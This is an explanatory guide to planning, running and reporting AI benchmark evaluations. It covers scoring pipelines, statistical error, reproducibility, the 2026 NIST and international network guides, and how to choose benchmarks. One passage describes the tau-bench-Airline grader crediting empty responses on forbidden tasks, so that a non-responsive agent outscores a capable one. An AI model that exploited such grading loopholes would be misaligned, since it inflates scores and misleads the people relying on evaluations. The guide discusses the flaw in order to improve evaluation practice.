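# Practice guidance for planning, running, debugging and reporting AI benchmark evaluations

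## What a benchmark evaluation involves

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark evaluation involves choosing a benchmark, running an AI model on the items, scoring the answers, calculating an overall score and reporting it. The models are mostly large language models, which take in text and continue it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Automatic scoring makes it easy to give dozens of models the same test, and people use the results for different purposes. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish between developers who want to know whether a new version has broken something, users who want a ranking, and scientists who want to measure an ability such as reasoning. They consider the scientists' use the most fragile, because there is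 no widely accepted way to define such abilities, even in people.

Test items differ in how much freedom they give the model. In a multiple-choice item, the model selects one of several given answers. An open-ended item, such as a request for a summary, has many acceptable answers, so evaluators usually grade the response against a rubric, a written description of what it must contain to earn each mark. In an agent task, the model works in an environment, such as a computer with a faulty program on it, and takes many steps with tools before anyone checks the outcome.

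### One item from file to score

Suppose a benchmark has 200 multiple-choice science questions, one of which asks for the average speed of a train that covers 150 kilometres in two and a half hours. The file holds the question, four options (50, 60, 65 and 75 kilometres per hour) and the key, which is B. The benchmark's creators have already decided which questions to include and which answers count as right, and the evaluator has decided how much of the set to use, which can matter a good deal. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, describes one whose creators reported 47,910 questions but released 3,000, of which only 661 were in English.

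A program next wraps the question in a prompt template, which adds instructions, labels the options and sometimes puts a few worked examples first. There is no standard template. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares how four public code libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. One library's template ends with an invitation to think step by step. Two require the last line to be the word "Answer" followed by a letter, and the fourth requests only the letter. Some of the libraries also add a system message, a standing instruction placed before the question.

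The evaluator then chooses the model settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and the default in those four libraries ranges from 0 to 1. The evaluator also caps the length of the response. A low enough cap might cut off the response to the train question after "Average speed is distance divided by". For models that reason at length before answering, the evaluator also sets the amount of reasoning. The model can run on the developer's own service, on another company's or on the evaluator's machines, and this has to be chosen too.

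There are two common ways to get an answer from a model. The first is to have the model write a response. The second, which evaluators often use for multiple-choice questions, is to have a program read the probability that the model assigns to each of the letters A to D as the next token and take the most probable letter as the answer, without the model writing anything. El Filali and Bedar point out that this second method is fast and easy to reproduce but can give too high a score to a model that happens to suit the benchmark's format.

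Suppose the model writes a short paragraph that ends "so the train averages 60 km/h", and the key is B. The grader, which may be a simple program, a second language model or a person, must find the answer in the text and compare it with the key. A program that searches only for a line with the word "Answer" and a letter will find nothing. The evaluator must decide beforehand whether a response with no recognisable answer counts as wrong or is excluded from the total. A recognised answer scores 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, although some benchmarks give part marks and some evaluators run several trials per item and combine the results.

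The overall score is usually the mean of the item scores. Berriche and colleagues write the whole chain as a nested function. For a benchmark $b$ and a model $m$, the score is

$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

From the inside out, $D$ is the dataset, $P$ is the prompt, $I$ is inference (the step in which the model produces its response under given settings), $E$ is the extraction and scoring of the answer, and $A$ is the aggregation of item scores into one number. The model is one argument in the formula, and people chose everything else. *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI institutes, calls the full set of such procedures the evaluation protocol.

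### The standard error of a score

On the invented benchmark the model gets 120 of the 200 items right, a score of 60%. With other questions of the same kind it would probably have scored a little more or less. The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference. If $p$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of items,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

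or about 3.5 percentage points. The formula treats each item as the toss of a weighted coin. A result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent results divides that variance by $n$, and the square root brings it back to the units of the score. Since $n$ sits under the root, halving the error takes four times as many items, 800 in this case.

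To build a 95% interval, evaluators usually go 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, which gives roughly 53% to 67%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeatedly drew sets of 200 items from the same large pool, tested the model on each set and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's success rate over the whole pool. An evaluator with only one interval cannot tell whether it contains that rate.

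The pool is an idealisation, since benchmark authors rarely draw their questions at random. Questions that share a passage or a source are also not independent, so the simple formula tends to underestimate the error. More elaborate statistical models are meant to account for this.

A score can also vary by chance when the model is run again on the same questions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) distinguishes this variation from how much the score would change with new questions. An interval based on the spread across items is meant to estimate the variation from new questions. Someone who cares only about these exact 200 questions has no question-sampling error and should look at repeated runs instead.

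### Why the procedure needs guidance

Biderman and colleagues drew on three years of maintaining the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free library that many researchers use to run benchmarks. Their paper centres on a difficulty they call the Key Problem. A correct answer can take many forms, so "B", "60 km/h", "sixty kilometres an hour" and "a kilometre a minute" all solve the train question. Ideally a program would detect that these mean the same thing, but the best programs for that job are language models, which are also what is being tested. Evaluators work around this by restricting the form of the answer, using a model to grade anyway, or paying people to grade, but all three methods are subject to error.

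They also compare the way benchmarks change through reuse to a game of telephone. Researchers release a benchmark with code written for the models available at the time. Others then rewrite the code for newer models and leave small decisions out of their papers. In MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, averaging over all questions instead of over subjects changes the score by several points, and many reports omit which method was used.

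Biderman and colleagues found their starkest difference between prompt formats when they tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. In the cloze format, the prompt leaves out the list of options and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The model scored 72.4% this way. In the format that MMLU made popular, which puts lettered options in the prompt, it scored 26.5%, about the same as guessing. The researchers remark that if the lettered format had been the custom at the time, they might well have concluded that their training data was worthless, and might have wasted a great deal of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

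No single format favours every model, either. On the harder part of ARC, Mistral-7B did far better with lettered options (72.4%) than with cloze (50.1%), while Llama-2-7B scored about 43% with both. Mistral's lead over Llama was therefore 7 points with cloze and 30 with lettered options.

Those models are old, and newer ones seem somewhat less sensitive to wording. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much within a single implementation. This result is reassuring about prompts for simple question-and-answer tests but provides little evidence about the other steps.

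Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how one of those steps, extracting the answer, affects the score. He ran the small open model Qwen3-8B once on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with numerical answers, and scored the same saved responses under three rules. Taking the last number in each response as the answer gave 90.37%. Accepting only a number that followed a particular marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from an intermediate step of the arithmetic.

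By the formula above, the standard error of each of the three scores is between 0.8 and 1.4 points, so it would not have shown that the scores could spread by nearly 36 points. Using more items reduces error from chance in the choice of items, but not error in the procedure.

Anyone who read twenty of the responses would probably have rejected the loose rule. The 2.5-point gap between the other two rules is arguably more worrying, because both look sensible and developers announce improvements of that size.

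Other steps can also change scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the model, prompts and hardware fixed and changed only the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a similar experiment on agent tasks that varied the memory and processing power available to the agent. The table lists their results with two more from Verma and one from the cybersecurity audit.

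| What the evaluators changed | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on response length, from 8 to 1,024 tokens | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.08% to 93.18% | Verma |
| Order of the same five worked examples | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 MMLU questions | 35.8% to 69.8% | Verma |
| Handling of where a response ends and where reasoning stops | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 85.9 points | Berriche and colleagues |
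| Inference engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 61.87% to 78.47% | Pape and colleagues |
| Computing resources, from strict limits to none | A Claude model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |

The most dramatic rows are broken runs. In the RedSage-Bench case, the evaluation code stopped the model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break before any answer, so the grader received empty text. Faults like this are easy to see when someone reads the responses.

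The Anthropic result is subtler because neither the tightest nor the loosest resource limit is a mistake. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources reduced crashes, but the success rate did not change by more than noise. Above that, agents began to succeed by installing large software packages that would previously have exhausted the memory. Tighter limits favor economical solutions over resource-heavy ones, so the limit partly determines which skill the benchmark measures.

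It is less clear whether any of this changes how models rank. Pape and colleagues found that their five models kept the same order as under the reference software in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception involved two models of nearly equal strength. Berriche and colleagues found larger changes. After they standardised prompts, settings and scoring, nine of ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. However, they changed many things at once, and some of the original pipelines contained faults. A large lead will probably survive a change of engine, but even a small change in setup may erase a lead of two or three points, which is often all that separates competing models.

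When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments on its draft guide in early 2026, it described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

If a reader doubts the 60%, the simplest check is for the original team to repeat the run with the same code, items and settings. Some variation is normal. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. Even with the temperature set to 0, the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points. One cause is that a provider processes many users' requests in batches, and the makeup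 of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic.

To reproduce a result, another group works from the first group's recorded items, code, settings and responses. With the saved responses, the second group can redo the scoring without running the model, and it should get exactly 60% under the same scoring rule. It can also generate new responses from the recorded settings, which is a harder test.

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Every Eval Ever* with three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared scores item by item with the official ones. They couldn't compare scores on one benchmark because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same recipe selected different examples. On another, one model's official responses were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real, though mostly wrong,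 answers.

Both discoveries required item-level records, but most published results include far less detail. On average across the 31 result formats that Batzner and colleagues collected, 23% of a format's entries give the temperature and 27% give the service or platform that ran the model.

To replicate a result, the second group writes its own code or builds its own items. Agreement is then stronger evidence, since a bug in the original code cannot explain it. Disagreement takes longer to interpret. Batzner and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 65B, for which different parties reported MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8%. The evaluation software turned out to explain the gap.

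*Artifact Review and Badging*, which defines the terms the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) applies to research papers, matches the usage above. Repeatability means that a team can repeat its own computation, reproducibility that an independent group can get the same result with the authors' materials, and replicability that an independent group can do so with its own materials. Until 2020, the ACM used reproducibility and replicability the other way round, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, so a claim of reproducibility in an older paper may refer to what the ACM now calls replicability.

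The claim one is trying to replicate also matters. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, repaired them and tested 19 agents on the corrected version. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). A claim that one agent beats another would therefore mostly have held up on the repaired tasks, while a claim that an agent can do 60% of them might not have.

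## The main guides and how they arrange their practices

Two public documents from 2026 give evaluators a procedure for the steps above. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first, a draft titled "Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models" (NIST AI 800-2), on 30 January. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) completed the second in July and based much of it on the first.

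### The NIST draft

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the US government, wrote the draft. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST says the practices reflect the centre's experience of evaluating the most advanced models with American AI organisations, and measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. The practices are preliminary and voluntary.

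NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop or use AI systems, or test them for others, but also for readers of evaluation reports, such as a procurement specialist choosing between two products. It considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, summarises the draft's advice that benchmarks best suit structured tasks with verifiable answers and content that stays stable over time. The earlier question about the speed of a train meets these conditions, but a request for a tactful letter of condolence does not, because people will disagree about which letters are good.

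The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 groups nine numbered practices into three stages. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, goes through them. In the first stage, evaluators define their objectives (practice 1.1) and select benchmarks that meet them (1.2). In the second, they design the evaluation protocol (2.1), write the code (2.2), run the evaluation and track the results (2.3), and debug it (2.4). In the third, they do the statistical analysis (3.1), share details and data (3.2), and report qualified claims (3.3), meaning claims that go no further than the evidence.

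Each practice has numbered points and sub-points. For example, the advice on contamination is in 1.2.4c. Contamination means that benchmark items or answers are in a model's training data or available to it during the test. Evaluators can use the numbers to state exactly which advice they followed and which they skipped, and critics can use them to propose changes to a particular line.

NIST labels some of the advice as emerging practice. Two examples in the Princeton comment are releasing transcripts (the full records of what a model received, wrote and did) and measuring a model's worst-case behaviour. The labels are provisional, since NIST asked commenters which practices are emerging and which the field already accepts. It also asked which terms to add to the draft's glossary. The glossary adapts some definitions, such as the one for robustness, from international standards.

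The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by 6 December. The evidence is indirect. NIST's online list of news about the centre's work includes no final version, but it doesn't include the January draft either. The Network's guide, finished just over three months after the comment period, still links to the draft. NIST announced the latest draft in the series, on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). That draft is numbered SP 2400-801, so a final version of 800-2 could also come out under a new number. For now, an evaluator who claims to follow the NIST practices should give the date of the draft.

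### The Network guide

The Network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, CAISI hosted the Network's members, along with companies and technical organisations, in San Diego to look for common ground on automated evaluation. The meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Around the same time, the Network adopted its present name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

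On 13 February 2026, the Network published a list of key practices and open questions from the San Diego talks. NIST's announcement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), calls the outcome a "preliminary consensus" that reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft CAISI had released two weeks earlier.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes three papers that members have since written about the open questions. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it. Canada's recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but not about material that could help someone build a weapon. France's discusses what to do first when time, computing power and expertise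 are limited.

The Network published the finished guide, its first, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside another AI conference. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models made by others, and expect these evaluators to use existing benchmarks. The Network chose automated evaluations as the guide's subject because they will probably be among the first that a new evaluator runs.

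The two guides are not independent. CAISI belongs to the Network and hosted the talks that led to the second guide. The Network describes its guide as building on the NIST draft and refers readers to the draft for more detail at least six times. When both guides recommend a practice, their agreement shows that public institutes in several countries were willing to endorse it. It is much weaker evidence that the practice improves evaluations, since the second group largely started from the first group's text.

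### The two guides stage by stage

The table matches the numbered practices of the NIST draft with the sections of the Network guide.

| Step | NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | Network guide (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| State the objective | 1.1 | B.1 |
| Choose benchmarks | 1.2 | B.2 |
| Design the evaluation protocol | 2.1 | C.1.1 |
| Adjust prompts and settings to bring out the model's ability | One of four design principles in 2.1, "performance optimization" | Separate section, C.1.2, "capability elicitation" |
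| Write the code | 2.2 | C.2 |
| Run the evaluation and track results | 2.3 | C.3 |
| Debug | 2.4 | C.4 |
| Analyse results and state uncertainty | 3.1 | No section; one item in the debugging list in C.4 |
| Share details and data | 3.2 | No section; advice on what to record in C.3 |
| Qualify the claims | 3.3 | No section; interpretation is out of scope |
| Define terms | Glossary | Terminology list |

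The two guides follow nearly the same structure up to debugging, differing mainly in how much weight they give to capability elicitation. NIST's four design principles for a protocol are comparability, external validity (whether the results hold in real use), cost control and performance optimisation. The Network kept the first three as principles and turned the fourth into about three pages of advice. This suits its readers, because an outside evaluator who has never worked with a model can easily mistake a poor prompt for a lack of ability.

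The Network guide has no section that matches NIST's third stage. Its advice to report a standard error or an interval is the first item in the debugging section's list of common problems, alongside models that look up the answers online and providers that serve a faulty version of a model. An evaluator who consults that section only when something seems wrong could easily miss the advice, because a missing interval doesn't make a run look wrong.

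The Network does cover some of the groundwork for stating uncertainty by recommending power analysis when evaluators choose a benchmark and again when they decide how many items to run. Power analysis calculates how many items an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size. A careful reader could therefore plan a precise evaluation with the Network guide, but would need the NIST draft or a statistics text to analyse the results.

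Preregistration, which means agreeing on the research approach and objectives before collecting any data, is even easier to overlook. The Network calls it best practice for AI evaluations, but only in the terminology list at the back, and doesn't make it one of the steps.

The guides also differ in vocabulary. In the Network guide, "evaluation" usually means the set of tasks that NIST calls a benchmark, and a "testing run" means giving those tasks to a model. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that others use the words differently. Its advice on how to "select evaluations" is about choosing a benchmark, but a reader used to NIST's terms could think it is about choosing a method of testing.

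The Network leaves out more than NIST does. It excludes building a benchmark and interpreting the results, as well as several kinds of testing:

- red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get around a system's protections
- agent evaluations
- assessments that need an expert in the field to judge the work
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
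- uplift studies, which measure how much a system improves what its users can do

Agent evaluations are probably the most serious omission, as models increasingly work as agents. Many of the problems described earlier, such as the effect of memory limits on Terminal-Bench scores, arise only with agents. The Network says that much of its advice also applies to agents, but thinks they raise further issues, such as how to build the software around the model and how to isolate the test environment. It refers readers to the NIST draft, which covers agents, and to other publications for guidance on these issues. UK AISI reports that the Network's members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

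### Other ways to arrange the advice

Some guidance takes the form of criteria to score. BetterBench, an early example from 2024, draws its criteria for a good benchmark from research papers and expert interviews, and scores 24 benchmarks against them. It concentrates on what a benchmark's developers can control, so it addresses the people who build benchmarks, a group the Network guide leaves out.

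METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has published an example protocol for agent evaluations, and the Network lists it in its recommended reading on agents. A worked example can give newcomers a whole procedure to copy, but they still have to work out which parts to change for other tasks.

NIST is trying a broader arrangement for AI systems of every kind, from statistical models to agents. It announced the draft, NIST AI 200-2, in August 2026 in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The organisation puts its system through "Events", with the help of "Tools", to collect data on the concepts it wants to measure. Corporate Compliance Insights lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organize,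 define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate.

These stages resemble those in NIST AI 800-2, since both documents begin with objectives and end with interpreting the results. However, 800-2 is for companies that have already decided to run a benchmark. A company using TEVV-Athlon first works out what kinds of tests it needs, and a benchmark might be only one of them or might not be needed. TEVV-Athlon is broader, so it cannot replace detailed advice on prompts, graders or standard errors.

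A sequence of stages is probably the best form for someone running a first evaluation, because it shows what to settle before changes become expensive, such as whether the benchmark is hard enough before paying for 10,000 trials. But some matters belong to several stages. Uncertainty depends on the number of items in the benchmark, the number of trials in the protocol and the statistical analysis, so wherever a guide puts this advice, some readers will reach it too late. When the Princeton researchers asked NIST to give more attention to reliability, they had to recommend changes to six of the nine practices.

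Evaluators also rarely complete the stages in order. The Network lists debugging last but advises evaluators to do it alongside the run, starting with small trial runs and returning to the protocol when they find a fault. The listed order is better read as the order in which to start thinking about each stage.

Scored criteria make comparison easy, because a reader can see which of 24 benchmarks lack a particular feature. But evaluators can meet a criterion without producing a sound result. The loosest of the three rules for finding answers in Qwen3-8B's responses lowered its score by nearly 36 points, yet evaluators who documented that rule would satisfy any criterion that requires them to document their scoring rule. If the criteria are added into a total, good documentation can also offset a serious fault, such as an answer key full of errors. Corporate Compliance Insights raises a related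 concern about TEVV-Athlon. It warns organisations against trying to show that a system has "passed TEVV" and says they should consider whether the evaluation told them what they needed to know about the system in its intended use.

Principles are more useful in situations that the writers of a guide did not foresee, but they can conflict. Suppose one model does best with a long prompt and another with a short one. The evaluator should give both the same prompt to make their scores comparable, but should give each the prompt that suits it to show what it can do. The Network keeps the scoring identical in every case and lets the purpose of the evaluation determine how far to standardise the prompts. This works for an evaluator with a single purpose, but some readers of a published score will have other purposes and will want the comparison that the evaluator decided not to make.

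An evaluator with a small budget can't tell from any of these forms what to do first. NIST asked commenters about the relative importance of its practices, and the Network describes priorities for evaluators with few resources as an open question. According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators to establish which decision the work will inform and which results would change it, and to begin with light tests that show whether a deeper look is worthwhile. That is sensible, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether to spend the next hour reading transcripts or running more trials.

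### What commenters said about the NIST draft's scope

The most direct criticism of the draft's scope came in a joint letter that 18 civil rights and civil society organisations sent to NIST on 31 March 2026. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that also signed, the effort was led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US group that works against housing discrimination.

In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA describes trying the draft on a practical case. It had several language models recommend houses to potential buyers and tested the models for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from certain areas because of their race. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator can follow every later practice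 well and still miss discrimination if nobody set out to look for it.

The signatories therefore concentrated on practices 1.1 and 1.2. They want the evaluation objectives for systems in fields such as housing, lending and employment to include testing for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when a system gives different outputs for inputs that are identical except for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. An evaluator could test for this by giving a model the same budget and preferences twice, changing only the buyer's stated race, and comparing the neighbourhoods it suggests. Disparate impact is a difference in outcomes between groups, which can arise even when a system treats identical requests alike. The signatories also want evaluators to document whether a chosen benchmark can detect such differences.

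They also objected to the draft's narrow audience. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, while the signatories believe that legal and compliance teams should help set the objectives. They didn't think automated benchmarks were enough in these fields either. NFHA had scored its housing test automatically, but people who checked the raw data found invented information and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The letter doesn't give the number of errors, so their effect on the results is hard to judge. Still, the experience fits the earlier examples of faults that people found only by reading the responses.

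The signatories ask NIST to "require" certain tests and to make others mandatory, which doesn't fit a document that offers practices for voluntary use. Their request about practice 1.1 would be easier to meet. The draft already includes worst-case behaviour among the things an evaluator may want to measure, so NIST could name discriminatory outputs as an example without changing the structure.

The signatories argue that developers did not design current benchmarks to detect the kinds of discrimination that AI systems can produce in regulated fields. If they are right, better advice in Practice 1.2 on choosing among those benchmarks won't help much, and someone has to build new ones. They ask NIST to put resources into this work. The Network guide doesn't help either, because it excludes both building benchmarks and measuring propensities.

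In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers also found the scope too narrow, but for a different reason. NIST focuses on capability, although it notes that many of the practices apply to other properties such as robustness. The researchers argue that reliability should be an objective in its own right. Suppose two agents have the same accuracy, each completing 70 of 100 tasks. One fails on the same 30 every time, so its operator can give those tasks to a person. The other fails on a different 30 in each run, and its operator never knows which results to check.

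To support the argument, the researchers cite their tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. They describe the findings as preliminary and the set of benchmarks as limited, and newer models may behave differently. They want NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle and to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers ran each task five times, which makes an evaluation roughly five times as expensive. That expense is often hard to justify for a rough comparison of average ability, but much easier to justify when an organisation plans to let an agent act without supervision.

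NIST does not appear to have replied publicly to either comment. It said from the start that it did not plan to publish the feedback, so outsiders may have to wait for a final version to learn which suggestions it accepted. The TEVV-Athlon draft is closer to what the coalition wanted, since NIST presents it as a way to assess the real-world impact of AI systems. However, the announcement does not mention discrimination or the letter.

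## Stating the objective and choosing benchmarks

As NFHA's housing test suggested, careful work later cannot make up for measuring the wrong thing. The Network therefore tells evaluators to decide why they are testing and what they want to measure before they develop or run anything. What they want to measure is called the construct, for example skill at graduate-level science questions. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct the evaluator says it measures.

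People often make claims about something other than what their benchmark measured. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, gives the example of claims about a model's mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering mathematics problems. A model might get many such problems right because it has memorised similar ones, and an evaluator couldn't distinguish this from reasoning by the score alone.

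### From the decision to the construct

Suppose an online furniture shop is deciding which of three models, if any, to license for answering customers' messages about orders and refunds. Following advice from the French institute (INESIA), as summarised by UK AISI, the shop might write down beforehand that it will license nothing unless a model handles at least as many messages correctly as its own staff do, and that it will choose the cheapest model within three points of the best. If it is going to license the cheapest model whatever the scores, it doesn't need to run the evaluation.

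The purpose also determines which errors matter most, whereas plain accuracy counts all errors the same. The Network gives the example of a company that uses a model to sort job applications. If the company fears missing strong candidates, it should look at recall, the share of strong candidates that the model picks. If it mainly wants to filter out weak ones, it should look at precision, the share of the model's picks who are strong. The shop has a similar choice, since it loses money when it pays a refund in error and may lose a customer when it wrongly refuses one.

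"Good at customer service" is too vague to test. The Network recommends an operational definition, which describes the ability in terms someone can check. The shop's definition might be that the model, given a message, the order database and the written refund policy, leaves the order in the state the policy requires and sends a reply that an experienced staff member would approve.

That ability includes finding the right order, applying the policy, changing the database, explaining the outcome and recognising when to pass the customer to a person. The Network advises evaluators to measure such sub-parts separately, or at least to keep one from distorting the measurement of another. A model that understands the refund policy but misreads the dates in the database will refuse valid refunds, and a shop that sees only a single score could easily conclude that the model doesn't understand the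 policy.

The shop should also list what the evaluation leaves out, perhaps telephone calls, messages in other languages and attempts at fraud. If a manager later proposes using the model for Spanish-speaking customers, anyone can check the list and see that nobody tested the model in Spanish.

### The argument that links items to the construct

The evaluator then needs to argue that a higher score means more of the ability. The Network asks for a rationale that connects the tasks and scoring to the definition, a comparison with existing tests of similar things, and a discussion of the benchmark's limitations. The shop could argue that the items resemble its customers' messages, that handling them well requires the sub-parts listed above, and that the grader accepts good handling and rejects bad. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false while the others are true.

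For agent benchmarks, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, express much of this argument as two equivalences:

$$\text{target capability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{positive result}$$

The equivalence on the left, which they call task validity, holds when an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. The one on the right, outcome validity, holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. In WebArena, a set of website tasks, limits on the number of requests prevented agents from finishing some tasks, so a capable agent could fail. In SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, the tests that check a repair can miss unusual cases, so a faulty repair can pass.

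Both conditions concern single tasks, so a benchmark about airline tickets could satisfy them in every task and still be a poor guide to how well a system handles furniture refunds. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* reports that participants in the Network's San Diego talks considered it essential that evaluations fit the setting where people will use the system and that tests reflect real interactions with users.

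### Direct, related and predictive benchmarks

Evaluators usually find candidates by surveying public benchmarks, many of which are included in free evaluation software. The Network wants evaluators to document how each candidate relates to the construct.

A benchmark measures the construct directly if its items sample the ability itself. For the shop, the items would be customers' messages with a working order database. The evaluator should check that the items cover the range of real messages and that their format matches real use. A multiple-choice test on the refund policy would fail the format check, because customers don't give the model a list of answers to choose from.

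Other benchmarks are only conceptually related to the construct, such as a reading comprehension test when the construct is the ability to apply a written policy. The Network wants evidence for such a connection from use cases, subject experts or threat models, which describe who might misuse a system and how.

A predictive benchmark need not resemble the job, as long as its scores predict an outcome the evaluator cares about, such as how many customers have to write again about the same problem. The Network does not specify what evidence would support a claim that a benchmark is predictive. A correlation across a handful of earlier models would be weak evidence, since newer models tend to be better at most things at once. Keller and colleagues list as an open question how well pre-release tests predict how a system will work after release.

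Researchers at Tsinghua University faced much the same choice as the shop when testing CHOPS, a customer service agent they had built. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes their reasoning. The researchers rejected datasets of questions about documents because these mainly test reading comprehension, and datasets about calling software tools because these concentrate on large collections of tools, complex reasoning and mathematics. Existing customer service datasets usually lacked the internal guides and working systems that an agent would have to consult.

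The CHOPS paper ended up using its own dataset, built from an online platform that runs practice physics olympiads. The dataset contains a database, several guides and question-and-answer pairs from real interactions, which people and language models then expanded. It measures the construct much more directly, but its material comes from a single unusual organisation. Carro and colleagues list over-specialised questions among the project's risks and note that the paper reports no steps against contamination.

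The shop could build a test from its own archive in a similar way. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* describes a method in which experts or representative users write reference questions and answers, and evaluators compare the model's responses with those answers. At the shop, experienced staff could write the reference answers.

### A plausible but wrong choice

Suppose the shop has no time for this and picks τ-bench-Airline, in which an agent uses tools to deal with airline customers. The choice seems sensible because the benchmark also involves a database and refund rules, and is far closer to the shop's work than a science exam.

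However, some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent should decline. Zhu and colleagues found that the grader also counts an empty response to such a request as a success. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

An invented example shows how this could mislead the shop. A benchmark has 62 requests that the policy allows and 38 that it forbids. Model A resolves 45 of the allowed requests and correctly declines 20 of the forbidden ones, so it scores 65. Model B resolves 30 of the allowed requests and takes no action on any of the 38 forbidden ones, often because it fails to respond, so it scores 68. Going by the total, the shop would prefer B, even though B resolves a third fewer of the allowed requests. Scoring the two kinds of request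 separately would reveal the problem, as would reading a few of B's empty replies.

### Checks on a candidate benchmark

Difficulty is quick to check. An item that all the candidates get right, or all get wrong, doesn't help to compare them. A benchmark is saturated when strong models score so high that it no longer separates them. If the shop's three models scored 96%, 97% and 97%, the remaining errors might come mostly from ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key. A saturated benchmark can still be useful if the purpose is only to confirm that a model meets a minimum standard.

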